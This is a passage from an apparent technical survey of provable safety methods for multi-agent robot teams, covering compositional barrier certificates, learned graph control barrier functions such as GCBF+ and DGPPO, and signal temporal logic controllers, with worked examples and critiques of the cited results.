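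A run that keeps visiting R must follow a path through the automaton from the initial state to R and then a loop back to R. The method lists all such paths with their loops and cuts them into overlapping triples of automaton states (q, q′, q″). Each triple gives a reachability task, and a barrier certificate for the network bounds the probability that a system starting in the region that moves the automaton from q to q′ reaches the region that moves it from q′ to q″.

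The bounds multiply along a path and add up over different paths. On a loop, a single bound below 1 is enough to show that the run repeats the loop forever with probability zero. For example, if one task on the loop has a probability of at most 0.9, the run completes the loop n times with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Each task has its own controller, and the system switches between controllers as the automaton changes state. If several transitions leave q′, one barrier certificate and one controller must cover them all, because the system can't apply two controllers at once. The number of certificates depends on how many regions the rule distinguishes. Three regions need at most six certificates, however large the automaton is.

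Ignoring S makes the method conservative. In an earlier example, the rule was that if robot 1 keeps coming back to the entrance, it keeps getting onto the bridge. The method could prove this rule only by showing that robot 1 eventually stops coming back.

### A ring of 300 rooms

The case study is a circular building with 300 rooms. Each room has a heater and two neighbouring rooms, and random disturbances affect its temperature. Every room uses the same controller and the same local function, a degree-four polynomial in the room's temperature. Finding the function and controller took up to 240 seconds.

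Apart from a negligible mixed term, the quadratic bound lets a room's function rise by 0.000135 times the square of its neighbours' combined temperature, but requires it to fall by 0.000559 times the square of its own. Around the ring, the permitted rises add up to at most 4 × 0.000135 = 0.00054 times the sum of the squared temperatures. This is less than the required fall of 0.000559 times the same sum, so the condition holds for any number of rooms. If each room had three neighbours, the factor would be 9 instead of 4, and the certificate would fail.

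If all rooms start between 17 and 18 °C, the network reaches the forbidden region, at or below 15 °C, with probability at most 0.0594. The rule requires the run to visit a certain automaton state only finitely often. The corresponding loop has a bound below 1, so Anand and colleagues conclude that the rule holds with probability 1.

These results are weaker than they sound, because the forbidden region contains only states in which all 300 rooms are at 15 °C or below at once. The sum of the B_i is at least 300 there and at most 300 × 0.0594 at the start, so the bound is 0.0594 for any number of rooms. (The totals printed in the paper are for 1,000 rooms, which does not affect the ratio.) If only one room is cold, the sum may be as low as 1. The bound on the probability that at least one room gets cold would therefore be 300 × 0.0594, or about 17.8, which is uninformative because it exceeds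 1. For a bound of 5%, each η_i would have to be at most 0.00017.

For robots, a single collision is usually enough to violate the rules, so the local certificates would have to become stricter in proportion to the size of the team. Still, this work comes closest to a certificate for temporal-logic rules with many agents. The method needs a known model and finds the controllers by optimisation rather than reinforcement learning.

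### Why a maximum fails with random disturbances

A maximum seems better suited to rules that one agent can break, because it reaches the threshold as soon as one local function does. Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates*, use a maximum for rules that a finite automaton can check within a fixed number of steps. They report a probability of at least 0.95 that 1,000 rooms all stay between 17 and 23 °C for ten steps. For 100 oscillators that all affect one another weakly, they report probabilities of at least 0.94 and 0.90 of satisfying the rule over seven steps from two starting regions. The computations took between ten seconds and a minute.

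However, the proof assumes that the expected value of a maximum is no larger than the largest of the expected values, which is false in general. For example, if two fair coin flips are each worth 0 or 1, each averages 0.5, but the larger of the two values averages 0.75.

The resulting bound cannot be right for large networks, because it does not depend on the number of agents. If each room fails independently with probability 0.0001, the risk of at least one failure is 0.0001 for one room and about 10% for 1,000, but the bound would be the same for both. The reported probabilities therefore have no valid proof. Without random disturbances, this problem does not arise, and the maximum works as in the small-gain example.

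### Learning the local functions

In a platoon of vehicles, a small change in speed can grow from one vehicle to the next until it becomes a stop-and-go wave. String stability means that disturbances do not grow in this way. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train neural networks as local Lyapunov functions that prove it. Their condition adds a disturbance d_i to the small-gain inequality:

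V_i(next) ≤ (sum of γ_ij V_j over agent i and its neighbours) + ψ|d_i|,

where each agent's gains γ_ij add up to at most 1 − ε. In the long run, the largest V in the team is then at most ψd/ε, where d is the largest disturbance. With ψd = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.5, whether the platoon has ten vehicles or a thousand.

The training procedure learns the gains together with the functions, and rescales each agent's gains so they always add up to 1 − ε. This ensures that the small-gain condition holds, so training only has to make the local inequalities true. A neural-network verifier then searches for states that violate them. If it finds one, the procedure adds nearby points to the training data and repeats. The controller can start as a policy from reinforcement learning, as it does for the automated vehicles in the platoon tests. Training then changes it as little as possible while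 making the inequalities hold. The other test systems are drone formations and small power grids.

If the agents' dynamics are also a learned model, the inequality needs a safety margin for the model's errors. Zhou and colleagues measure these errors on a grid of points and use limits on how fast the functions can change to bound the errors between those points. Suppose an agent has two state variables, one neighbour with two more, and a one-dimensional disturbance, which makes five inputs. If the grid spacing is 0.1, the real and learned dynamics each change by at most 2 per unit of input, and V_i changes by at most 1 per unit of state, then the margin is at least 0.45 even if the model is perfect at every grid point. With 20 values per input, the grid has 3.2 million points, and having three such neighbours instead of one would raise this to 512 billion because there would be nine inputs.

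As stated, the condition with this margin cannot hold at the target state, because all the V_j are zero there when there is no disturbance, and V_i would have to become negative. The check therefore has to exclude a small region around the target, and the proof then shows only that the agents end up near the target.

### Reusing certificates in larger teams

An agent's inequality involves only its own state, its neighbours' states and the disturbance, so identical agents in identical surroundings can share a certificate. In a ring of ten identical robots, checking one is enough. If a new vehicle joins the back of a platoon in which each vehicle responds only to the one ahead, only the new vehicle needs checking, because it does not affect the others.

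Zhou and colleagues also prove that certificates carry over from a verified network to a new one if each agent in the new network corresponds to a different verified agent with the same dynamics and matching neighbours. They present this as a way to get from small networks to large ones, but the new network can't be larger than the verified one, because no two of its agents can correspond to the same verified agent. This restriction seems unnecessary. In a ring of 300 identical robots, every robot has the same local situation as one in a ring of three, so the inequalities proved for the three hold for all 300, even though 100 robots correspond to each verified one. It is enough that each robot's own neighbours correspond to different robots.

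Real agents are rarely identical and may differ in parameters such as a vehicle's response strength. If the dynamics depend linearly on these parameters and the local Lyapunov functions are convex, a certificate that holds at the extreme parameter values with the same gains also holds for all values in between.

### Neighbours that come and go

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) extends the approach to safety and to neighbours that change. Each robot must eventually reach its goal region and stay there, without ever entering an unsafe region, which in LTL is G ¬unsafe ∧ F G goal. A robot's neighbours are the nearest few robots within its sensing range. Each robot i has a Lyapunov function V_i for the goal, which depends on its own state, and a barrier function h_i for safety, which depends on its own state and its neighbours'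 states.

Time is continuous, so the conditions limit rates of change. In the formation example, V_i would change at a rate of at most −0.2V_i plus 0.1 times the sum of its neighbours' values. The gains must again be small enough for the team to converge, but this time the limit counts every robot that could ever become a neighbour. If each of ten robots could at some point be a neighbour of every other, the gains must be below 0.022, even if no robot ever has more than one neighbour at a time. This is stricter than necessary, because the argument about the largest V also works with only the neighbours present at each moment.

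The barrier condition has no such limit. A state is safe if h_i ≥ 0. While the neighbours are safe, their terms in the condition can only raise the required rate of change of h_i. When h_i reaches zero, its rate of change must therefore be at least zero, so h_i cannot become negative. But when another robot comes into range, the inputs of h_i change abruptly, and h_i must not jump below zero when they do.

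Zhou and colleagues trained four simulated robots to drive in formation past three obstacles, and a simulated platoon of one leading vehicle and three followers. They initialized the platoon's controller with reinforcement learning and the robots' controller by imitating a hand-designed one. The trained robots reached their goals without collisions, but the researchers had difficulty finding valid certificates for a baseline that ignored interactions between agents. Their method applies certificates to several agents and, in the platoon, to reinforcement learning, but it handles only this one temporal-logic pattern. The verified networks are small, so a guarantee for a large team would depend on reusing them.

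### A rule that neither robot can keep alone

A sum of local functions can fail to prove the no-sharing rule. Suppose that nothing is random, and that robot 1 crosses while robot 2 waits at its entrance, and then robot 2 crosses. Let B₁ depend only on robot 1's position and B₂ only on robot 2's, and suppose that their sum must never rise. Robot 2 does not move while robot 1 drives onto the bridge, so B₁ must be at least as large at the entrance as on the bridge. The same is true of B₂ when robot 2 crosses. The sum at the start is therefore at least as large as it would be with both robots on the bridge, so it cannot prove that they never meet there.

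Requiring that the maximum of the two functions never rise also fails. To detect a meeting, at least one function must reach the threshold whenever its robot is on the bridge, but then that robot cannot cross even when the bridge is empty.

One solution is to let each function use the neighbours' states, as the barrier functions of Zhou and colleagues do. With two robots, each function then takes the whole joint state as input, but in a large team it still takes the states of only a few neighbours. Graph barrier functions also use neighbours' states, and all agents share one function.

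Another option is to replace the rule with requirements that each robot can meet by itself. Suppose the robots pass a digital token between them, and each is allowed on the bridge only while it holds the token. If the communication system guarantees that there is only one token, the two requirements together imply the no-sharing rule. Assume-guarantee contracts for shields use the same principle.

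The signal rule needs no token, because each robot can obey it without knowing where the others are. A local certificate can bound each robot's probability of entering before the signal, and the probability that any robot does so is at most the sum of these bounds. For ten robots with a bound of 0.001 each, that sum is 0.01.

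## One learned barrier function shared by all agents

The no-sharing rule requires barrier functions that use the neighbours' states, but the agents can all use the same function. A graph control barrier function is a single function that every agent evaluates on its own surroundings. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) prove that one such function can keep a team of any size free of collisions, and they train a neural network to serve as one. However, avoiding collisions is their method's only safety rule, and the method is not reinforcement learning because it trains the agents' policy without rewards.

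### A value for each neighbourhood

The team forms a graph. Each agent is a node, and so is each point where an agent's laser range finder hits an obstacle. An edge joins an agent to every node within its sensing radius R. The function h takes the states of an agent and its neighbours and returns one number, h_i for agent i, with h_i ≥ 0 on the states it accepts as safe. Time is continuous, and the function must satisfy

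(rate of change of h_i) + α(h_i) ≥ 0

for every agent, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = h, an agent whose value is 0.5 may lose value at a rate of up to 0.5 per second, and an agent whose value is 0 may not lose any. As with any barrier function, a value that starts at or above zero stays there, so the agents never collide if every collision makes at least one agent's value negative.

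Suppose that robots can sense one another up to 10 metres away and must stay at least 2 metres apart. For a robot at distance d, let w(d) be (1 − d/10)² if d is below 10 and 0 otherwise, and let

h_i = 1 − (sum of w(d) over the neighbours)/0.64.

Since w(2) = 0.64, h_i is negative whenever another robot is closer than 2 metres. One neighbour at 5 metres gives h_i = 0.61, two give 0.22 and three give −0.17. The last value is negative even though no robot is too close, so this function is more cautious than the rule requires.

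If the robots control their speed directly, the inequality can always hold from a safe start, because they can all stop, which keeps their values constant. If they need distance to brake, the function has to use their speeds as well as their positions, because two robots 2.1 metres apart may be approaching each other too fast to stop in time.

Because h_i also changes when the neighbours move, the inequality constrains the joint policy, even though each agent chooses its action based on its own neighbourhood.

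### When neighbours enter and leave

For h_i to vary smoothly over time as the set of neighbours changes, a graph control barrier function must not depend on nodes at distance R or more, and its slope with respect to a node's state must be zero at that distance. The function above meets both requirements. A robot at 10 metres has no effect on h_i, and a robot at 9.9 metres lowers it by less than 0.0002.

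In the formal definition, the barrier function h takes a fixed number M of nodes, including the agent itself. Without obstacles, M is the largest number of agents that can fit within the sensing radius while staying at least the minimum distance apart. The GCBF+ experiments used a sensing radius of 0.5 and a minimum distance of 0.1. On a plane, at most 120 other agents can fit within that radius of an agent at that spacing.

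### Why the theorem covers any team size

Adding a robot at the far end of a warehouse does not change what robot 1 observes or what its neighbours do, so robot 1's inequality is unaffected. If every agent's inequality holds, the team is safe however many agents it has. Unlike the small-gain condition, the theorem does not limit how strongly agents may affect one another, because any such effect is already part of the rate of change of h_i.

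However, the definition requires the inequality to hold for every team of M or more agents, so the theorem does not specify how large a team to check. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, find a sufficient size for agents that move in discrete steps. Let D be the farthest an agent can move in one step. Any agent within R of agent i after the step is at most R + 2D away before it, and its action depends on agents up to R farther out. Agent i's inequality therefore depends only on what is within 2R + 2D of agent i before the step. If the inequality holds for the largest number of agents that can fit into a circle of that radius, it holds for every larger team.

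This number can be large. With a sensing radius of 0.5 and a spacing of 0.1, more than 300 agents fit into the circle even if D is close to zero. Training with eight agents never produces such crowded states, so it does not show that the inequality holds in them.

The proof also assumes that each agent's motion depends only on its own state and action. Robots that push the same box violate this assumption, because each one moves the box against the others.

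### How GCBF+ trains the function

The designer supplies a nominal controller, which drives each agent towards its goal and ignores collisions, and a model of how the agents move. GCBF+ then trains two graph neural networks together, one for h and one for the policy. Each network uses attention weights to set how much each neighbour counts when combining their information, so it can handle any number of neighbours.

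To generate labels, the algorithm runs the current policy. It labels a state unsafe for an agent if that agent is in a collision, and safe if the agent avoids collisions in that state and for the next T steps. It leaves all other states unlabelled. For example, a robot that moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and is 1 metre from a wall will hit the wall in about 0.59 seconds even if it brakes fully, which is about 20 of the simulator's 0.03-second steps. The algorithm leaves this state unlabelled with T = 32, the value used in most of the experiments, but would wrongly label it safe with T = 4. In tests, safety dropped with T = 4, while T = 64 kept all agents safe but made the policy slightly too cautious.

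The loss for h has three parts. With a margin of 0.02, each one adds a penalty when the network fails a condition on a sampled state:

- h must be at least 0.02 in states labelled safe;
- h must be at most −0.02 in states labelled unsafe;
- the rate of change of h plus α(h) must be at least 0.02 in every sampled state.

The algorithm estimates the rate of change of h from its values at two successive steps. Because this rate depends on the neighbours' actions, the third part also adjusts their policy.

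The policy network has its own loss, which trains it to imitate a corrected action. At each sampled state, an optimiser finds this action, which is the joint action closest to the nominal one that still satisfies every agent's inequality. An earlier version imitated the nominal action directly, which conflicted with the safety goal. Policies close to the nominal controller hit obstacles, and safe policies strayed from it. Imitating the corrected action removes this conflict. Computing the corrected action requires the whole team's state, but each agent can run the trained policy using only information from its neighbourhood.

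### From eight agents to a thousand

Zhang and colleagues trained the networks for about three hours with eight agents and eight obstacles, then tested them with up to 1,024 agents. They simulated five kinds of agents, from simple points to drones with realistic flight dynamics, and ran three trained policies from 32 random starts each.

In teams of more than 1,000 agents, more than 80% avoided collisions. If the rate was close to 80%, about 200 agents per run collided. Most of these tests were far more crowded than training. The simplest agents, for example, trained with 0.5 agents per unit of area, but the largest test had 16.

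When the researchers instead enlarged the area and added 128 obstacles, more than 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision. The density was at most twice that of training. This suggests crowding matters more than team size, although the obstacle tests used only agents with simple linear dynamics.

InforMARL, a reinforcement-learning method with a collision penalty, got almost all agents to their goals but caused more collisions than GCBF+. In the two tasks with nonlinear dynamics, GCBF+'s success rates were 44% and 45% higher, where success means reaching the goal without a collision. A hand-designed barrier function with a cautious setting was about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer agents reached their goals with it.

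The share of agents that reached their goals under GCBF+ also fell as crowding increased. The policy stays as close as it safely can to a controller that heads straight for the goal, so two agents blocking each other may stop and wait forever without breaking the rule against collisions.

The hardware tests used small Crazyflie drones. Six drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, and in eight more trials they did so around large obstacles. If the 32 trials were independent, they are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%. In other flights, eight drones swapped places, drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved around, and four drones landed on moving ground vehicles. A laptop calculated the commands from the drones' measured positions, so the trials did not test whether each drone could run the policy with only its own sensors.

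### Learning the barrier function and the policy together

GCBF+ requires a model of the agents' motion and a controller that can do the task. Discrete Graph CBF Proximal Policy Optimization (DGPPO), the method in the 2025 paper, requires neither. It combines multi-agent reinforcement learning with a learned barrier function, but the only temporal-logic requirement it handles is still "always stay out of the forbidden states".

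Here the sign is reversed, so a positive h means that an agent is unsafe. For a fixed policy, let V be the highest value of h from the current state onward. As with Def-MARL, V never rises along a run, so the exact V is a barrier function. DGPPO can therefore learn its barrier function by running the policy and recording the highest h from each state onward.

The inequality is V(next) ≤ (1 − a) × V(now), with a = 0.3 in the experiments. An agent with V = −0.2 can then move only to states where V is at most −0.14. With a = 0, V can never rise, and in tests the agents became too cautious and did worse at the task. With a = 1.2, the same agent could move to a state where V = +0.04, which is unsafe, and tests with this value produced an unsafe policy.

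Each agent has to estimate V from its own observations. The proof that V is a valid graph barrier function assumes that these observations determine V exactly, which is often false. For example, a robot can't observe another robot that is out of range but about to drive into its path, so its observations are the same whether or not the other robot is there.

DGPPO checks each agent's recorded transitions separately when updating the policy. If a transition satisfies the inequality, the update uses the ordinary estimate of how the action affected the task. If it violates the inequality, the update leaves out that estimate and makes the action less likely, in proportion to the size of the violation. This requires only the recorded next state, not a formula for the agents' motion.

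Zhang and colleagues also tried constraining the average of the inequality over all transitions. The resulting policy was not safe, because slack in some states offset violations in others. A third version stopped improving task performance whenever the data contained any violation. Its policy was safe but performed the task much worse.

The policy chooses actions at random during training, so that it can discover better ones, but V describes a policy without randomness. DGPPO therefore runs each policy twice, once with random choices and once with its most likely actions, which doubles the amount of simulation. Learning V from the random runs alone made the agents both less safe and worse at the task.

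### Comparison with penalties and multipliers

The main experiments used three agents and seven tasks. In four tasks, agents with range finders had to reach assigned targets (with simple or car-like motion), spread out over several goals, or form a line. In the other three, they pushed a box from the inside, pushed a package past obstacles, or turned a heavy bar to a given angle. The baselines were InforMARL with several penalty weights, including one that increased during training, and MAPPO-Lagrangian with several settings of its multiplier.

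DGPPO had the lowest task cost of all methods with a safety rate near 100%, and it used the same settings in every task. The penalty and Lagrangian baselines usually achieved either safety or good performance, depending on their settings, and a setting that worked in one task could fail in another. MAPPO-Lagrangian ignored the constraints at learning rates below 0.1, which is a million times its default, and at 0.1 both cost and safety fluctuated sharply during training. DGPPO trained in about 12 hours, compared with 10 for the penalty method and 14 for the Lagrangian one.

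In the line task, DGPPO performed about as well with five and seven agents as with three. The baseline with an increasing penalty was mostly safe with five agents but not with seven. In the bar-turning task, doubling the data for the three best baselines to match DGPPO's extra runs did not consistently improve their results.

In the package task, replacing the learned barrier function V with h reduced the safety rate by about 15%. The raw h changes only as an agent gets close to a collision, while V changes early enough for the agent to brake.

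DGPPO trained a policy with eight agents. The policy kept 100% of agents safe in a team of eight, 98.7% in a team of 32 and 98.5% in a team of 512, where about eight agents per run broke a constraint. These tests used the same density as training, and Zhang and colleagues caution against using the policy at much higher densities.

Later tests by another group support this caution. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained several methods with three agents, then tested them with up to 21 on a map of the same size. DGPPO and the penalty and Lagrangian baselines all became less safe as the map grew more crowded. The group's proposed method, which uses a learned planner to choose short-term targets and a fixed, hand-designed controller to avoid collisions, stayed safer. The comparison comes from the designers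 of a competing method, but it is consistent with DGPPO's stated limits.

### What the networks do not prove

The theorems require the barrier function to satisfy its inequality in every relevant state, but training only reduces violations on sampled states, and neither GCBF+ nor DGPPO formally verifies the finished network. The safety rates therefore measure how often agents collided in tests, and no theorem guarantees them. They also count agents rather than runs, so even if 98.5% of 512 agents stay safe, every run may include a violation.

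The GCBF+ network's architecture also violates one of the theorem's conditions. Its attention weights come from a softmax, so they are always positive. Even a neighbour at the edge of the sensing range has a small nonzero weight, so h generally jumps a little when a neighbour enters that range. Zhang and colleagues measured these weights and found that they approach zero near the sensing radius. A proof would need a bound on the remaining jump and a margin large enough to absorb it.

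For agents that move in discrete steps, h may jump, as long as the inequality holds across each step. The 2025 paper shows that, when the neighbours change during a step, it is sufficient for h to give zero weight to any agent farther away than R − 2D, where R is the sensing range and D is the farthest an agent can move in one step. In the paper's range-finder tasks, R is 0.5 and the speed limit is 10 units per second along each axis. An agent at that speed moves at least 0.3 units in a step of 0.03 seconds, so R − 2D is negative and h would have to ignore every other agent to meet the condition. Agents that start from rest stay well below the limit during these short runs, but the condition still requires a sensing range that is large compared with the distance agents can cover in one step.

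A controller proven safe may still break constraints in simulation. Guo and colleagues prove that their fixed controller is safe in continuous time, yet up to 2% of agents broke a constraint in their tests. They attribute this to discrete time steps, a limit on how many neighbours the controller considers, and incomplete observations. Random disturbances would widen the gap between proof and simulation. Neither GCBF+ nor DGPPO has a theorem that covers such disturbances, so neither guarantees safety for a robot that occasionally misreads the signal.

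### Adding memory to each agent

Graph barrier functions enforce rules about the present state, such as a minimum distance, whereas the signal rule depends on history. A planner can handle such rules instead, and researchers have built one for signal temporal logic on GCBF+. Alternatively, the monitor's state can be added to each node, as the product system does for the whole team. Neither GCBF+ nor DGPPO does this, so the rest of this section is an inference from how their functions and proofs work.

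GCBF+ already gives each node a code for its type, and the monitor's state ("waiting", "permitted" or "bad") could be another input. Training would label a state unsafe if the monitor is in "bad". Range finders cannot detect another robot's monitor state, so robots would have to send it to their neighbours.

h is assumed to vary smoothly, but it can jump when the monitor changes state. An upward jump is harmless, and the flash can cause one because it permits more actions. But suppose a rule bans all robots from the bridge as soon as an alarm sounds. A robot that is halfway across then breaks the rule immediately. If the alarm can sound at any time, h has to be negative everywhere on the bridge even before the alarm, so no robot can ever cross. To make crossing possible, the rule would have to give robots enough time to leave. In discrete time, the inequality can include the monitor's changes,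 but it must hold for every event that might occur at the next step.

Extra memory also makes the inequality harder to check. If 20 robots in a neighbourhood each have a monitor with three states, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of monitor states for every arrangement of the robots. If all the robots observe the same flash at the same time, their monitors agree and there are far fewer combinations to check.

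Global rules are harder still, because they break the assumption that only nearby agents matter. Suppose that at most three robots may be in a zone 50 metres long, and that each robot can sense 10 metres. A robot at the west entrance observes the same thing whether two or three robots are at the east end, so h has the same value in both cases. The rule allows the robot to enter if there are two but not if there are three, so to be safe it must stay out in both cases. The argument for teams of any size fails too, because a robot far outside the circle of radius 2R + 2D can now make an action unsafe. The no-sharing rule has the same problem if the bridge is longer than the sensing range.

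Broadcasting the number of robots in the zone is not enough. If two robots are inside and one more enters from each end at the same step, the zone then contains four. Each robot's inequality would have to account for every other robot that might enter, wherever it is, so the check would again involve the whole team.

This problem doesn't arise in a small zone if all robots in it or near its edge can sense one another. For a larger zone, the team could extend the bridge's token scheme to three tokens and use a graph barrier function to keep out robots that don't have one.

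## Timed rules for groups of agents

Whether robots can meet a deadline depends on the elapsed time as well as their positions. Two robots 5 metres apart that have to meet within 10 seconds may be on schedule after 4 seconds but too late after 10. A monitor could count the steps, but at 0.03 seconds per step it would need more than 300 counter states. A barrier function can instead take time as an input. Signal temporal logic (STL) suits this approach because its robustness value measures how far a run is from breaking a timed rule.

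### Robustness in numbers

Suppose that two robots have to come within 2 metres of each other in the first 10 seconds to hand over a parcel, and must stay at least 1 metre apart throughout. If d is the distance between them, the rule is

F[0,10](d ≤ 2) ∧ G[0,10](d ≥ 1).

At each moment, the first condition has margin 2 − d and the second has margin d − 1. As before, "eventually" takes the largest margin in the window and "always" takes the smallest, while "and" takes the smaller of the two results.

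| Closest approach within 10 seconds | "Eventually" part | "Always" part | Robustness of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | −0.4 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 m | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 m | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

No run can score above 0.5, because moving closer than 1.5 metres lowers the second margin and staying farther away lowers the first. Robots that are still 2.4 metres apart after 10 seconds and meet a second later score −0.4, since the late meeting doesn't count.

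Robustness scores a finished run. To keep the rule while moving, the robots need a condition that they can check at every moment.

### A safe set that shrinks

For the meeting, let the permitted distance after t seconds be D(t) = 11.8 − t metres, and let b = D(t) − d. Robots that start 10 metres apart initially have b = 1.8. If b never falls below zero, they are at most 1.8 metres apart after 10 seconds, so they meet the requirement with at least 0.2 metres to spare. The safe set, defined by d ≤ D(t), shrinks until it contains only states that fulfil the task.

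The barrier condition is the usual one, (rate of change of b) + α(b) ≥ 0, but b now falls by 1 per second even if the robots stand still. With α(b) = b, the robots have to approach each other at 0.6 m/s or more when b = 0.4, and at 1 m/s or more when b = 0.

*Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2020) constructs barrier functions for a group of agents. For an "eventually" rule, the safe set has to be small enough by the end of the time window. For an "always" rule, it has to be small enough from the start of the window to the end. When a window closes, the method removes its function, which can only enlarge the safe set.

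If a rule has several parts with functions b₁, b₂ and so on, they combine them into

b = −(1/η) ln(exp(−ηb₁) + exp(−ηb₂) + …).

The combined value b is never above the smallest of the functions, so b ≥ 0 ensures that all of them are non-negative. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary. With η = 10, two functions that both equal 0.05 combine to about −0.02, even though both are non-negative.

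In the 2020 paper, the safe set shrinks exponentially. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2021) uses a linear schedule, which takes less time to compute and makes the robots less likely to reach the limits of their motors. For the meeting, both schedules go from 11.8 to 1.8 metres, but after the first second the linear one permits 10.8 metres, while an exponential one that would level off at 1.5 metres permits only 8.7.

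### Dividing the duty within a group

Each rule applies to its own group of agents, and no agent belongs to two groups. The function b depends on the states of all agents in the group, but each agent controls only its own motion, so the agents have to divide the required change in b among themselves.

Requiring robots to contribute equally can force some to move impossibly fast. Suppose b has to rise by 1 per second, and it rises by 1 for every metre robot 1 moves but by only 0.01 for every metre robot 2 moves. If each robot has to contribute half, robot 1 must drive at 0.5 m/s and robot 2 at 50 m/s. As robot 2's influence on b approaches zero, its required speed grows without limit.

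Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore make each agent's share proportional to its influence on b. Robot 1 contributes about 99% of the rise and robot 2 about 1%, and both drive at 0.99 m/s. The shares can jump when an agent's influence vanishes, so the agents' commands can jump too. The proof uses a theory of differential equations that allows for these jumps.

At each moment, an agent looks for the smallest control input that covers its share. To do this, it needs the states of its group and a model of its own motion, but not models of the others' motion. The agents may also exert unknown forces on one another. If these forces have a known upper limit, each agent adds a margin for them to its share.

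Each agent's computation doesn't depend on the number of other groups, so a thousand robots in groups of three need no more computation per robot than a single group of three would. A rule that applies to all thousand robots would put them in one group, and the barrier function would take their whole joint state as input.

Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that every run satisfies all the rules with a robustness of at least r, a value computed beforehand by optimisation. The theorem assumes that each agent can push its state in every direction at any moment. This excludes cars, which can't move sideways, and robots that control only their acceleration. It also assumes no limit on the strength of the control inputs. If the two robots had 1 second to meet instead of 10, the method could still certify the rule, but they would have to approach each other at about 8 m/s.

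### Which timed rules fit

The method covers rules that use "always", "eventually" or "until" with bounded time windows. Each operator can apply to one condition or to several joined by "and", and the rules themselves can also be joined by "and". The method does not cover rules that use "or" or that put one temporal operator inside another, as in "whenever the alarm sounds, leave within 30 seconds".

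The construction also requires every margin to be a concave function of the state, meaning that its value midway between two states is at least the average of its values at the two. The meeting margin 2 − d is concave, but the separation margin d − 1 is not. The separation margin is +1 when robot 1 is 2 metres to the left or right of robot 2, but midway between those two states the robots are in the same place and the margin is −1. Concavity gives b a single peak. Without it, the robots could get stuck in a state where no small movement raises b, although b keeps falling as time passes. So for the example rule, the construction can ensure that the robots meet, but not that they stay a metre apart.

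Likewise, only some of the bridge rules fit. "Robot 1 is past the far end within 60 seconds" fits, and so does "neither robot passes the stop line in the first 20 seconds". The signal rule doesn't fit if nobody knows in advance when the signal will flash, because the time windows are fixed before the start. The no-sharing rule doesn't fit because it requires robot 1 or robot 2 to be off the bridge, and "or" isn't available.

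### Four simulated agents

The 2020 paper tests the method on four agents that move in a plane. In a transport task for agents 1, 2 and 3, agent 1 has to be in region A from time 5 to time 10. Agents 2 and 3 then have to keep a formation with it until it reaches region B, which it must do by time 20. Agent 4 is a group of its own and has to visit two other regions in set time windows while staying within certain boundaries. Forces unknown to the agents pull them towards one another, and there is also random noise.

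Finding the two barrier functions took 50 and 13 seconds on a small computer, and each control calculation took 0.006 seconds on average. Lindemann and Dimarogonas report a robustness of at least 0.005. This is a narrow margin for regions at least 1 unit wide, but they searched only for functions that satisfied the conditions and did not try to maximize robustness.

The result also depends on the reading of "until". The paper's definition requires agents 2 and 3 to be in formation from time 0, but its construction enforces the formation only from time 10, when the window starts. The 2021 paper corrects this by requiring the first part of an "until" rule to hold from the beginning.

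The certificate covers the timed tasks but not collision avoidance. A separate repulsion term pushes agents 1, 2 and 3 apart, but it does not include agent 4, and there is no proof that the agents never touch.

The 2021 paper adds an experiment with three real robots that can drive in any direction. It also notes that if a disturbance pushes b below zero, the barrier condition requires b to rise again, so the robots return to the safe set, which is useful on hardware.

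This work uses a certificate and temporal logic for several agents, but it does not use reinforcement learning. The agents' dynamics are known, and an optimiser finds the barrier functions.

### A learned planner with a graph barrier function

In *Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to plan a series of waypoints for each agent and a GCBF+ controller to steer the agents along them while avoiding collisions. Each agent has to satisfy the same STL rule by itself, so the method doesn't handle joint tasks such as meeting each other.

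The planner uses a graph neural network to compute a first waypoint for each agent from the agents' starting positions. A second, smaller network adds the other waypoints one at a time. Training increases the STL robustness of the planned waypoints and reduces their distance from the positions the agents actually reach, because agents that dodge one another may never arrive at their planned waypoints. Training differentiates through a model of the agents' motion, so it is not reinforcement learning.

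The usual alternative is mixed-integer planning, which translates the rule into equations and yes-or-no variables and gives them to a solver. If the solver also has to prevent collisions, the number of variables grows with the square of the number of path segments and with the number of agent pairs, which rises from 10 for five agents to 496 for 32. In a test of one such planner, planning took 292 seconds for three agents that had to visit two places in order. With five agents, the solver had not finished after 50 minutes.

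For the main comparison, Eappen and colleagues therefore used a mixed-integer planner that plans for each agent separately and ignores collisions. Its plans went to the same GCBF+ controller. The agents moved like simple cars and had four tasks: visiting three places in order, visiting them in any order, visiting them repeatedly, and choosing between two pairs of places. The share of agents that completed the task without a collision was as follows:

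| Task | Learned planner, 8 agents | Mixed-integer, 8 agents | Learned planner, 32 agents | Mixed-integer, 32 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 95.0% | 97.5% | 66.9% | 59.4% |
| Any order | 100% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 53.8% |
| Repeated visits | 100% | 80.0% | 85.6% | 38.8% |
| Choice of pair | 100% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 18.1% |

(The paper describes these as percentages of runs, but with 30 runs per test a value such as 88.1% is impossible, so they must count agents.)

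The learned planner took less than 0.1 seconds to plan, while the mixed-integer planner took up to 112 seconds for 32 agents. But the learned plans took longer to carry out, often with about twice as many steps.

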